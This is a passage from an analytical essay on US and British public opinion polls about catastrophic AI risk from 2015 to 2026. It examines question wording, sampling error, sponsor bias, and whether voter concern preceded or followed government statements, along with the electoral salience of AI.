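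An older poll shows how much agreement with a statement can differ from considered judgement. According to AI Impacts, the pollster Morning Consult found in 2017 that 50% of Americans agreed AI was humanity's greatest existential threat and 31% disagreed, though few people outside the field were discussing the idea then. Six years later, after ChatGPT and the pause letter, YouGov let respondents rate AI alongside other threats, and four of the others still ranked above AI.

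Questions that list several worries have a similar weakness. Elsewhere in the Reuters questionnaire, Ipsos asked whether people were concerned about five things, and 68% were concerned about the increased use of AI. The figures for a default on the national debt, a surge in immigration, the next presidential election and being shot were all between 65% and 73%. About two-thirds of Americans appear to be concerned about almost anything a pollster asks about, so the 68% on its own is weak evidence of how they view AI in particular.

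### Concern and likelihood

The British poll has the lowest figure partly because Ipsos asked what people expected to happen. In that poll, 19% thought AI was likely to lead to human extinction, 18% thought it neither likely nor unlikely, 54% thought it unlikely and 9% did not know. People often worry about things they consider unlikely, such as house fires. They can also consider something likely without worrying about it. In YouGov's second poll, 62% of Americans considered an act of God at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it.

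The difference between concern and likelihood cannot fully explain the gap, because YouGov's second poll also asked about likelihood, and 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, more than double the British figure. Ipsos offered a middle answer, which nearly a fifth of its sample chose. It also polled a different country, five months later, through a probability panel. Any of these differences could have lowered the British figure, but nobody ran an experiment to find out which did.

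Even polls that asked for a number got very different answers. Public First offered Americans six options for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within a hundred years, and the median answer was 1%, the third-lowest option. Rethink Priorities got a median of 15% for extinction by 2100. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) calls such answers "very sensitive to framing" and argues that people's true estimate, if they have one, must be far below 15%, since they rate several other dangers as bigger. It seems right to doubt that they have one. Most people had presumably never considered the question, and when Ipsos asked Britons how much they knew about AI, 59% said a little and only 4% a lot.

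The 54% who thought extinction unlikely should not count as opponents of government action. In the same poll, 60% said the UK government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 52% saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for national security. Those answers were probably more useful than the one on extinction to a minister judging whether a safety summit would be popular.

Ipsos published the results in November, the month of the Bletchley summit, but interviewed people between 14 and 20 September. This was before both the summit and the prime minister's October speech on losing control of AI, so the answers can't reflect the effect of either event, despite the November publication date.

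### The AI Policy Institute's July poll

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in August 2023 with a press release saying that 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. But the YouGov poll behind that figure had asked 1,001 voters how concerned they were about such a threat, and being concerned about it doesn't necessarily mean believing in it.

AI Impacts copied out the toplines, the full list of answers to each question. Asked about the threat to the human race, 24% of respondents were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned. That adds up to 76%, or 43% without "somewhat". Both totals are correct, but the higher one includes the most popular answer, "somewhat concerned", which covers everyone from people who were really uneasy to people who thought it would be impolite to dismiss the idea.

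The answer options probably drew more people into that middle group. As AI Impacts lists them, three options expressed some degree of concern and only one expressed unconcern, "not at all", which 18% chose. Voters who were not very concerned had no obvious option. YouGov's April poll did offer "not very concerned", and 23% picked it. If all of them had chosen "somewhat" instead, YouGov's total would have risen from 46% to 69%, most of the way to AIPI's 76%. Some would have chosen "not at all", so this is the most that the missing option could explain.

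AIPI and the press have published conflicting versions of two other results. One is the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. The headline section of AIPI's press release gives 83%, but the list of findings below it gives 86%. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported 86%, while AIPI's home page still has 83%. The toplines support 86%, with 28% of voters calling such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely. Rounding cannot explain the lower figure, because each of the three numbers could be off by at most half a point, which puts the true total between 84.5% and 87.5%. Without "somewhat likely", the total is 53%.

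The confusion over slowing AI down also arose because AIPI asked about it more than once. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. On a separate question, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to go faster. Both 72% and 82% are real results, but the press release wrongly paired the 72% from the second question with the 8% from the first. Axios and the summary of the Sentience Institute's survey repeated the mismatched pair. AIPI's home page now correctly pairs 82% with 8%.

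In a third version of the question, AIPI asked voters whether they would welcome a halt to AI progress or a significant slowdown, and 62% agreed while 26% disagreed. Among the same 1,001 people, in the same few days, support for what a headline would call slowing AI was therefore 82%, 72% or 62%, depending on the wording. Stopping is drastic, but going "slowly and deliberately" sounds like common sense and need not mean going slower than now.

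### How much the sponsor matters

In its press release, AIPI openly describes a mission to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and says the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". A pollster with those aims has reason to choose questions that bring out worry and to lead with the largest totals. It could also leave disappointing results unpublished, which could bias the public record even if every published poll were honest. AI Impacts raises the possibility of selective publication about two other organisations with possible agendas, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities.

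The best check on AIPI's results is to compare them with other pollsters' results on similar questions. The closest match is the extinction statement of May 2023, which several pollsters put to the public nearly word for word. In three polls, clear majorities agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority: 70% in AIPI's poll, 55% in YouGov's own early June poll, and 59% in Rethink Priorities' poll. AIPI's figure is 11 to 15 points higher than the others, perhaps partly because it polled voters instead of all adults or because of the questions that came before.

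The gap between support for slowing AI down and support for speeding it up depends on whether a poll offered the current pace as an option. Public First offered it in March, and 39% chose it, while 33% wanted to slow down and 11% to accelerate. The Sentience Institute found that 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and only 2.5% thought it was too slow. AIPI's 72% therefore includes many people who would have accepted the current pace. Still, few people in any of these polls wanted AI to go faster. Gallup later asked a question that also made people choose, and the split was almost the same as AIPI's 82% to 8%. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.

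Other results from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) are little or no higher than other pollsters'. Its *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards*, a second release from the July survey, reported that about half of voters backed a legally mandated pause. In April, YouGov had found 57% to 61% support for a pause when the question did not mention a legal mandate. AIPI found 56% support for a federal agency to regulate AI, one point above Monmouth's figure. It also reported that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics", which did little to help its case.

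So the institute's role is a good reason to read the toplines instead of its headlines, but not to discard the poll. Its more recent work makes this easier. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), tested whether their preferences held when the wording changed, and published the full results.

For the history of 2023, the bigger danger is comparing polls from different series. YouGov's 46% in April and AIPI's 76% in July came from questions with different wording and different answer scales. Plotted together, they look like a thirty-point surge of fear. The British prime minister first used the word "existential" in public between the two polls, so that surge would seem to support the leaders-first account. But when YouGov asked Americans its own question again in November, 43% were concerned.

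## Comparing opinion before and after the statements

Polls must repeat the same question to show whether opinion moved before or after the official statements, since wording alone can change the answers a great deal. In January 2023, the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated the share at 48% in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities. Optimism surely did not grow fivefold in eleven weeks, especially since the pause letter came out during that time. Monmouth described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may make people picture something frightening, and offered fewer answers to choose from.

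Polls with different designs can disagree even about which age groups are more worried. In the same January poll, worry about AI as a threat to human existence rose with age, from 46% of adults under 35 to 61% of those 55 and older. About ten weeks later, YouGov found the reverse, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and older.

Repeating the question removes most of this problem, but pollsters can date a change only to the period between two rounds of interviews, called waves.

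Repeated questions about AI are also scarce. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* describes most surveys on the subject as snapshots. The two recurring surveys it recommends cover job losses from automation and whether robots will surpass human intelligence, so neither measures fear of a catastrophe.

### Worry before the pause letter

The earliest baseline comes from 2015. Between 30 March and 2 April that year, the Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 Americans and asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. It repeated the question word for word, along with several others from the first poll, in a survey of 805 people between 26 and 30 January 2023.

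| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| Have heard a lot about recent developments | 12% | 35% |

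Nine of the eleven points came from people who were very worried. The answers about jobs, quality of life and the balance of harm and good hardly moved, so Americans had not simply turned against the technology as a whole. Those flat results also make it less likely that a change in how the institute found its sample caused the rise, because a different sample would probably have shifted the other answers too.

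Sampling error could still be to blame. The margin of error on the difference between two separate polls is larger than the margin on either one:

√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the margins of the two polls. The institute published ±3.1 points for 2015 and ±5.7 for 2023, which gives ±6.5 for the difference, well below the 11-point rise. But only the 2023 margin accounts for the design of the sample, mainly the loss of precision from weighting.

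A simple random sample of 805 people would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the survey's design multiplied the 2023 margin by roughly 1.65. If the same factor applied in 2015, that year's margin was really 5.1 points and the margin on the difference was 7.6. The rise is larger than that too, so it very probably happened, though it could have been as small as 3 points or as large as 19.

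The interviews ended seven weeks before the date on the pause letter and eight weeks before the British white paper, so neither the letter nor any official statement of 2023 can have contributed to the rise. Two older official documents, the American science council's 2016 report and Britain's 2021 strategy, appeared between the waves, but both played down the danger and few Americans can have read either.

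The waves are almost eight years apart, though, so the rise could have come at any time from 2015 on, including the last two months, after ChatGPT's release. By late January 60% of Americans had heard of products like it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (2023), a research institute, surveyed 13,350 people in ten European countries and the United States in January and February 2023, before the letter. More of them totally agreed that AI needs careful management than respondents had about five years earlier. That question is much milder than one about human existence, but the result makes it less likely that the rise in worry was peculiar to one telephone poll.

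More news about AI cannot explain the rise in any simple way. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments nearly tripled, but in both years these people were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If following the news had made people afraid, those who had heard a lot should have been more worried than the others.

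The result weakens any leaders-first account in which ministers, or the signatories of the pause letter, started the alarm. It fits the common-shock account if the rise came late, and the order of events fits the voters-led account. But earlier events are awkward for the voters-led account. In 2015, 44% of Americans were already worried about AI as a threat to human existence, yet a year later the White House body advised that such concerns should have little impact on policy. If worry drove the government, the later rise of eleven points must have changed policy when the existing level of worry had not.

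### Rises that overlap with the turn

YouGov's British tracker asks people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing "Robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023. *Likelihood of various human extinction events* (Field, 2023), an entry in a catalogue of British surveys on religion, reports that YouGov interviewed 2,076 adults for the last wave on 31 May and 1 June. The interviews therefore came after the joint statement of 24 May and while the extinction statement of 30 May was in the headlines.

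The rise therefore cannot show that British voters moved before their government did. It happened at some point in the roughly sixteen months between a poll taken before ChatGPT's release and one taken just after the extinction statement. With samples this large, the margin of error on the difference is about 2 points, so the rise was not due to chance. Otherwise, the 17% is consistent with every account of whether opinion led or followed. If the British turn is dated more strictly, to 7 June, the later poll came six days before it, which is hardly long enough for the poll to have influenced anyone.

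The start of the window is slightly uncertain too. YouGov's 2023 article dates the earlier figures to February 2022, while YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) records interviews with 1,747 people on 21–23 January. Both put AI at 7%, so the starting figure for AI is the same either way. But nuclear war rose from 43% in the January tables to 55% in 2023, and the article says AI was the only cause to have gained. A second survey in late February, after Russia invaded Ukraine, would explain the mismatch, as would an error in the article.

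The older survey waves are more useful than the latest one. Britain's first official mention of catastrophic AI risk was in its national strategy of September 2021. Only about 7% of Britons then named AI among the likely causes of extinction, barely up from five years earlier, so a surge of public fear did not prompt the mention.

The tracker also measures whether people think the government should develop realistic contingency plans for each threat, and opinion on this question began to move earlier. Support for plans about robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. YouGov called this the biggest single change for any threat in that period. By the 2023 wave, support had reached 64%.

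| The government should plan for | January 2022 | May–June 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI | 43% | 64% | +21 |
| Nuclear war | 79% | 88% | +9 |
| A meteor or asteroid | 57% | 62% | +5 |
| A pandemic | 84% | 87% | +3 |
| A volcano or tsunami | 61% | 64% | +3 |
| Climate change | 81% | 82% | +1 |

Support for preparation rose for every threat in the table, by an average of about 4 points for the five besides AI. Perhaps 17 points of AI's 21-point rise were therefore specific to AI, with the rest due to greater support for preparation in general.

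These figures fit the permissive account best. Planning for AI was about as popular in 2023 as planning for asteroids. In 2022, 72% of Britons wanted contingency plans for the bees dying out, a larger share than has ever wanted them for AI in this series. A government that prepared for any of these would meet little resistance, but there is no sign in the answers that voters would punish a government that didn't.

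In the best-known US series, Pew Research Center asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% on 12–18 December 2022 to 52% on 31 July–6 August 2023. Pew interviewed 11,201 people for the second wave, and the 14-point rise is far larger than any plausible sampling error. Over the same months, the share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the "more excited" share by five.

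The December 2022 wave began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, and its 38% is almost the same as the 37% of November 2021. The 2021 wave used slightly different wording (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the strictly comparable series starts in December 2022. Evidently the release did not alarm people straight away. If ChatGPT was the common shock, its effect came over the following months, as more people tried it or read about it and as GPT-4 arrived.

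In this series, unlike the British tracker, opinion changed before the government did. The whole 14-point rise was in place by early August, and American leaders did not plainly name catastrophic risk until 30 October and 1 November. The voters-led account requires this order. It also means that American officials cannot have caused the rise by warning of catastrophe, because they had barely done so by then. But they had been talking about AI's dangers in general since April, which is closer to what the question measures. The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement also fall within the same period. For the United States, the series is therefore consistent with three explanations, which are that voters pushed the government, that experts alarmed voters, and that the technology unsettled everyone.

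Among people who had heard a lot about AI, the "more concerned" share rose by 16 points, to 47%. Among those who had heard only a little, it rose by 19 points, to 58%. If alarm had spread through news coverage of expert warnings, concern should have risen more among people who followed the news closely than among everyone else, and it did not. This evidence is only suggestive because people moved between the groups, and the share who had heard a lot grew by seven points between the waves. The rise was just as even across ages. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows increases of between 13 and 16 points in all four of its age groups.

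*Public attitudes to data and AI*, a tracker survey by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, compares about 4,300 online interviews from June and July 2022 with about 4,200 from August 2023. A growing share of people expected AI to have a negative effect on society, and many recognised existential risks. The centre thought this recognition likely reflected how visible "this narrative" had been in the months before the interviews. This is an elite-cue explanation, but the survey did not test it. ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement both came between the two rounds of interviews, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

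### Movement after the statements

If expert or official warnings frightened the public, worry should have risen after them. The narrowest test is a pair of Rethink Priorities surveys in which Elsey and Moss asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. The first, on 14 April 2023, had 2,444 respondents, and the second, on 2–3 June, had 2,407. The seven weeks between the surveys included Hinton's departure, the British joint statement and, three days before the second survey, the extinction statement.

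Almost nothing changed. The share who worried only a little or not at all went from 72% to 68%. Within that, "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, while "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. Rethink Priorities (2023) summed up the difference with a measure called the probability of superiority. Pick one person at random from each survey. The measure is the chance that the June person is the more worried of the two, plus half the chance that they are equally worried:

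*P*(June > April) + ½ × *P*(June = April)

A result of 50% means no difference. The rounded shares give about 37% for the first term and 32% for the tie. Adding half the tie to the first term gives roughly 53%. The published figure, from unrounded data, is 52%, and its range of uncertainty includes 50%.

This is fairly strong evidence against a sudden panic after the extinction statement, at least in America. But three days may be too short for a warning to reach people who don't follow the news, and someone could come to believe that AI might end humanity without worrying about it every day. The two surveys' questions about extinction can't show whether opinion changed, because Rethink Priorities changed the format. In April, 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, people had to name a percentage, and only an estimated 13% would have chosen exactly zero.

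YouGov's polls also found no clear rise in support for a six-month pause. Support for the plain wording was 57% in April and 56% in YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), from 1–5 June. The June questionnaire listed the pause right after a question that quoted the extinction statement, which if anything should have raised support. But only a third of the April sample saw the plain wording, so the margin of error on the difference is at least 6 points, and the polls could have missed a small rise.

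In Britain, the share of people who first thought of risks to humanity's survival went from 17% in May to 18% in the week of the Bletchley summit, and the share who first thought of everyday matters went from 52% to 50%. YouGov found that attitudes on every question in the survey had stayed the same for six months.

Those six months were the busiest of the British government's turn toward catastrophic risk. If a prime minister's words could make catastrophe people's main concern, the share should have changed noticeably, but it moved by only one point. That counts against the simplest leaders-first account, in which ministers are the leaders. It is also a problem for the voters-led account, because there is no sign in these answers that the public was growing more alarmed while the government stepped up its plans.

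YouGov gives no exact date for the May survey, so the baseline for this finding may already reflect coverage of the extinction statement. Ministers may also have been the wrong people to deliver a warning. In October just 14% of Britons were confident that current and future governments could regulate AI, and people without that confidence may not take their view of AI from ministers.

YouGov's question to Americans about AI ending the human race is the most direct measure of catastrophic worry taken both before and after the government turn. The later results come from YouGov itself, except the one for late 2024, which MarketingProfs, a marketing publisher, reported.

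| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Between April and November 2023 concern fell by three points. Whether that fall is real depends on the baseline. For November, a simple random sample of 1,989 would have a margin of 2.2 points, but YouGov's weighting adds to that. Its June poll of 2,000 people had a published margin of 2.6, so 2.6 is a fair estimate for November too. Scaling up the first April poll in the same way gives a margin of about 0.8, and the margin on the difference is

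√(0.8² + 2.6²) ≈ 2.7

On that comparison a three-point fall only just exceeds the margin, and rounding alone could account for the excess. Measured from the second April poll, with its margin of about 3 points, the same fall has a margin of

√(3² + 2.6²) ≈ 4.0

and could easily be chance. The safe reading is that concern fell slightly or stayed level.

The more important result for the four accounts is that concern did not rise. Even on the second, looser comparison, an increase of more than about one point is unlikely. Meanwhile, after seven months of warnings from experts and governments, the share of Americans who were "not at all" concerned rose from 17% in the first April poll to 23% in YouGov's November poll, a change far too large to be sampling error.

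That result is hard to reconcile with an account in which leaders spread alarm to the public over the summer and autumn. But it doesn't rule out an effect from the pause letter, because the series has no reading from before the letter. If the letter had raised concern sharply in late March, the series would start at the peak and show only the decline. There is also no reading between April and November, so concern could have risen in June and fallen again without appearing in the series.

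This comparison also gives little support to the view that voters led the government. Concern about extinction was no higher when the White House issued its executive order than it had been in the spring, so this fear did not build up in the months before the order. The Pew series supports that view better, because general concern about AI did grow before the order. General concern and concern about extinction can move in opposite directions. In June 2023, YouGov found that 35% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, and by March 2024, 42% expected its effects to be negative, though the question wording differed slightly. Concern about extinction fell over roughly the same period.

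### Opinion after 2023

Pew's later waves show that general concern about AI has depended little on governments. The "more concerned" share was 51% in August 2024, 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026, so it has hardly changed since the summer of 2023. The first of these waves came nine months after the executive order and the Bletchley summit. A brief reaction to either could have faded by then, but a lasting one should still have been visible.

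The steady total hides large shifts by age:

| Age | December 2022 | August 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and older | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

After August 2023, concern grew by as much among adults under 30 as it had before, but it fell among those aged 50 to 64. These changes were slow. In the earlier period, every age group had shifted in the same direction within eight months, as one would expect from an event or message that reached everybody. Opinion therefore seems to have changed for different reasons in the two periods.

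Rethink Priorities found a modest increase where Pew found none. Rethink Priorities (2025) repeated its question about daily worry in mid-2024 and between February and April 2025, the second time with about 5,600 people. A randomly chosen person in 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one from April 2023, and a 57% chance compared with June 2023, counting ties as half. Most of the increase had occurred by the 2024 survey. The two series would agree if worry grew between June and August 2023, after the second Rethink Priorities survey and before Pew's. It is just as possible that daily worry kept growing while the balance of concern and excitement did not change.

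Concern about extinction has followed a different path. It sank to 36% in late 2024 and was still only 37% the following March, in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By June it was back at 43%, as YouGov (2025) reported. Each of the two 2025 polls has a margin of about 4 points, so the margin on their difference is 5.7, and the six-point recovery is only just outside it. (A 2026 YouGov poll found 41% concerned, but YouGov had asked about "a technology" ending the human race, so its figure does not extend the series.)

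The slump gives a little support to the view that voters led. When Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, fear of extinction was near its lowest point in the series, so a defender of that view could argue that the pressure had gone. But most Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI, and the policy did not return when fear of extinction rose again. By June 2025, four months after Vance's speech in Paris, that fear was as common as it had been in November 2023, three weeks after Harris's speech in London.

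## Checking for electoral pressure

When an issue puts electoral pressure on politicians, people usually bring it up without prompting and rank it above other problems, and many feel strongly about it. Parties usually take different positions on it, each hoping to gain from the contrast, and some people eventually vote because of it. Immigration shows all of these signs in American politics. In 2023, catastrophic AI risk showed almost none of them, although concern was high when pollsters asked about it.

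### The 2017 and 2018 surveys

Even before ChatGPT, Americans expressed high concern about AI but gave it low priority. In a 2017 Morning Consult poll of 2,200 US adults, 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat. A year later the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed about 2,000 Americans, who placed AI near the bottom of 15 global risks.

In the survey behind that ranking, reported in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, each person saw five of the 15 risks, estimated how likely each was to happen within ten years, and rated how bad it would be. Weapons of mass destruction got the highest average impact rating, 3.0 out of 4, and respondents put the chance of their use at 49%. They considered AI one of the less likely and less harmful risks, close to synthetic biology. On average, they expected AI to do about as much damage as a failure to address climate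 change, but thought the AI risk was less likely to happen.

Both results can be true because the pollsters asked different kinds of questions. Morning Consult named one threat and asked people to agree or disagree, so nobody had to compare AI with nuclear war. GovAI asked people to rate AI on the same scales as other dangers, and only for the next ten years.

GovAI's researchers suggest that people may have expected the danger to come later. Elsewhere in the survey, 12% thought that machines able to outperform the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks would have an "extremely bad" effect, possibly human extinction. Another 21% expected a bad effect on balance. But the median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines existing within ten years, so the researchers' explanation works only if people expected the harm to come well after the machines. The simpler explanation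 is that most people had never considered how the two answers fitted together.

Other answers in the 2017 poll support the simpler explanation. Only 38% called AI unsafe, so at least 12% of the sample agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat without calling it unsafe. Morning Consult concluded in *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (2017) that people feared the abstract threat less than tangible uses. About seven in ten were uncomfortable with AI performing surgery or flying a plane.

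*Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation Though Respondents Admit Limited Knowledge* (Scherer, 2017) reported that 71% of respondents supported national regulation of AI, but only 37% did so strongly, and 48% had heard little or nothing about the technology. Scherer judged the support broad but not deep, and too weak "to make this a campaign issue anytime soon". Public opinion was permissive, in that a member of Congress could have backed regulation or ignored it with little political risk.

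### Issue rankings in 2023

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words, and lets them give more than one answer. Gallup (2023) interviewed 1,013 adults between 3 and 25 April, just after the pause letter. Of these, 18% named the government or poor leadership, 14% the economy in general and 9% the cost of living. About two people named "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. In three of the six previous polls, going back to September 2022, nobody had mentioned it. With so few answers the estimate is rough, but the true share of adults who would name it was very probably no more than about 1%.

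Gallup's question picks up sudden changes in public concern, so it could have caught a sudden alarm about AI. Between the March and April polls, the share naming guns jumped from 1% to 7%, presumably because of the school shooting in Nashville on 27 March. The pause letter reached the press the same week, but hardly anyone named technology. AI Impacts cited Gallup's series in September 2023 to conclude that AI was the most important political issue for less than 1% of people.

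Someone who named jobs may have been thinking of automation, and, as Wlezien argued, a low ranking can mean that other problems are worse, not that people don't care. The practical effect for a politician is similar, though, because a voter who cares about AI but cares more about inflation will probably vote on inflation.

People are more likely to express concern about AI when a poll lists the issues, since they do not have to think of it themselves. On 19–22 May, Fox News (2023) asked registered voters how concerned they were about a list of issues, and 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI. That is high, given that it excludes anyone only mildly worried. But voters were more concerned about most of the other issues, led by inflation at 90%, the future of the country at 88% and crime at 81%. Only white supremacy, Islamic terrorism and the coronavirus ranked lower.

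AI ranked in the bottom third of issues in the Fox poll, though sources differ on its exact place. Fox News put it 11th of 15, tied with climate change, while AI Impacts put it 13th of 16. The list has 16 entries, so the two ranks are consistent if Fox left out the future of the country as too broad to be an issue and AI Impacts listed AI after climate change despite the tie.

AI ranked just as low when polls asked about catastrophes. In Public First's March poll, it came sixth of seven dangers ranked by how much people worried about them, and AI Impacts reports that only 28% saw a real risk of it leading to a breakdown in civilisation. In April, Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any of the other four threats named.

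When Fox asked voters for their main reaction to AI without suggesting answers, the most common reply, from 16%, was that it was frightening or dangerous. Only 4% mentioned a threat to jobs. But few people looked for more information. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit.

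Feelings about government action were also moderate. In another Fox News poll in April 2023, 35% of voters thought it was very important that the federal government regulate AI, and 41% thought it was somewhat important. Few Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI a lot in their daily lives.

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) provides the best evidence of unprompted opinion in Britain. In a survey for Rethink Priorities a year later, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years.

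| Cause of extinction | Share writing it down |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

This question makes people more likely to name AI, because it asks them to think about extinction. Even so, a smaller share named it than in 2023, when YouGov included AI in a list and 17% of Britons chose it. The surveys differed in other ways too, but Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of the idea until someone mentions it, or may think of it but fear looking silly. Either would weaken electoral pressure, because voters are unlikely to raise a fear with a candidate if they forget it or are embarrassed by it.

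### Campaigns and party competition

Both countries held national elections in 2024, the first since their governments' turn. If politicians had thought catastrophic AI risk would win them many votes, they would probably have campaigned on it.

The party programmes covered AI policy only briefly. In its manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Their platform contained no discussion of whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

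Elsey and Moss single out Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, for raising no concerns about AI in its manifesto. Yet in their survey, a few weeks after the British election, Reform's voters tended to be the most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction. They treat this result cautiously because Reform voters were less likely to write down climate change, which left more room for less obvious answers. Still, a party competing for voters worried about AI would hardly have left those concerns out of its manifesto.

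The lack of competition makes sense given who was worried. Wlezien's symbols can show why. Let *b* be the weight a voter gives to AI and *S* the policy the voter wants, and let *P*₁ and *P*₂ be what two parties promise. The first party's advantage with that voter is

*b* × (|*S* − *P*₂| − |*S* − *P*₁|)

If both parties promise the same thing, the term in brackets is zero and neither gains votes on the issue, however worried the voter is. Electoral pressure therefore also requires the parties to differ in a way that voters notice.

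In 2023 neither party had much electoral reason to differ from the other on AI risk. In the May Reuters/Ipsos poll, according to Business Insider, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI posed risks to civilisation. AI Impacts found that support for regulation was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and that it had been almost identical in 2017, at 73% and 74%. A party that called for caution could expect its rival to do the same without upsetting voters, while opposing caution would have annoyed its own supporters.

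In the Fox poll, climate change and AI each concerned 56% of respondents, but climate change concerned 79% of Democrats. White supremacy concerned 54% of respondents overall, including 81% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. A Democratic candidate could use climate change or white supremacy to motivate supporters and draw a contrast with the opponent, but worry about AI was spread too evenly across the parties to be used that way.

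Broad agreement can also be an opportunity. A party that moves first on a popular policy may win votes before its rival catches up. But the size of the prize depends on how many people vote on the issue. Suppose that 0.5% of voters treat AI as their main issue, more than Gallup found in April 2023, and that one party wins them by 60 to 40. Its lead grows by

0.5% × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.1 percentage points

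The same split among the 9% who named the cost of living would be worth 1.8 points, so a campaign manager with limited time would talk about prices.

### Salience by 2026

Concern about AI grew after 2023, but few Americans considered it the most important issue. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% named computers or technology in any poll between March and September 2026, while 30% named the government or poor leadership in September. In July, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted local candidates for Congress to discuss (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). The economy led with 29%, and fewer than 4% mentioned AI. Just before the November elections, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

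A question that allows only one answer can hide an important issue. In May 2026, Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) found that 1% of likely voters in closely fought districts wanted Congress to make AI its top priority. But only 2% chose the conflict with Iran, which was clearly politically relevant.

Fox's repeated question about concern is better at showing gradual change. Fox News asked it again on 20–23 March 2026:

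| Extremely or very concerned about | May 2023 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| Political divisions | 79% | 80% | +1 |
| Iran getting a nuclear weapon | 71% | 66% | −5 |
| Ability to pay bills | 64% | 70% | +6 |
| AI | 56% | 66% | +10 |
| Attacks by Islamic terrorists | 50% | 73% | +23 |

The ten-point rise for AI is about twice the margin of error on the difference, so it is very probably real. But nine other worries still ranked higher, and terrorism overtook AI.

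Party competition changed more than the rankings did. Daniller and colleagues found that 22% of Americans agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither. The share answering "neither" was higher for AI than for any of the other eleven subjects, with the budget deficit second at 33%. Two months later, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted the Republicans than the Democrats to handle AI. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, so either could still try to gain one.

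Their supporters had also begun to diverge. In a September poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. In 2023, Trump's voters had been the more worried group. The two polls asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the 24-point gap gives Democratic candidates a new reason to raise the subject.

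### Local costs, jobs and catastrophe

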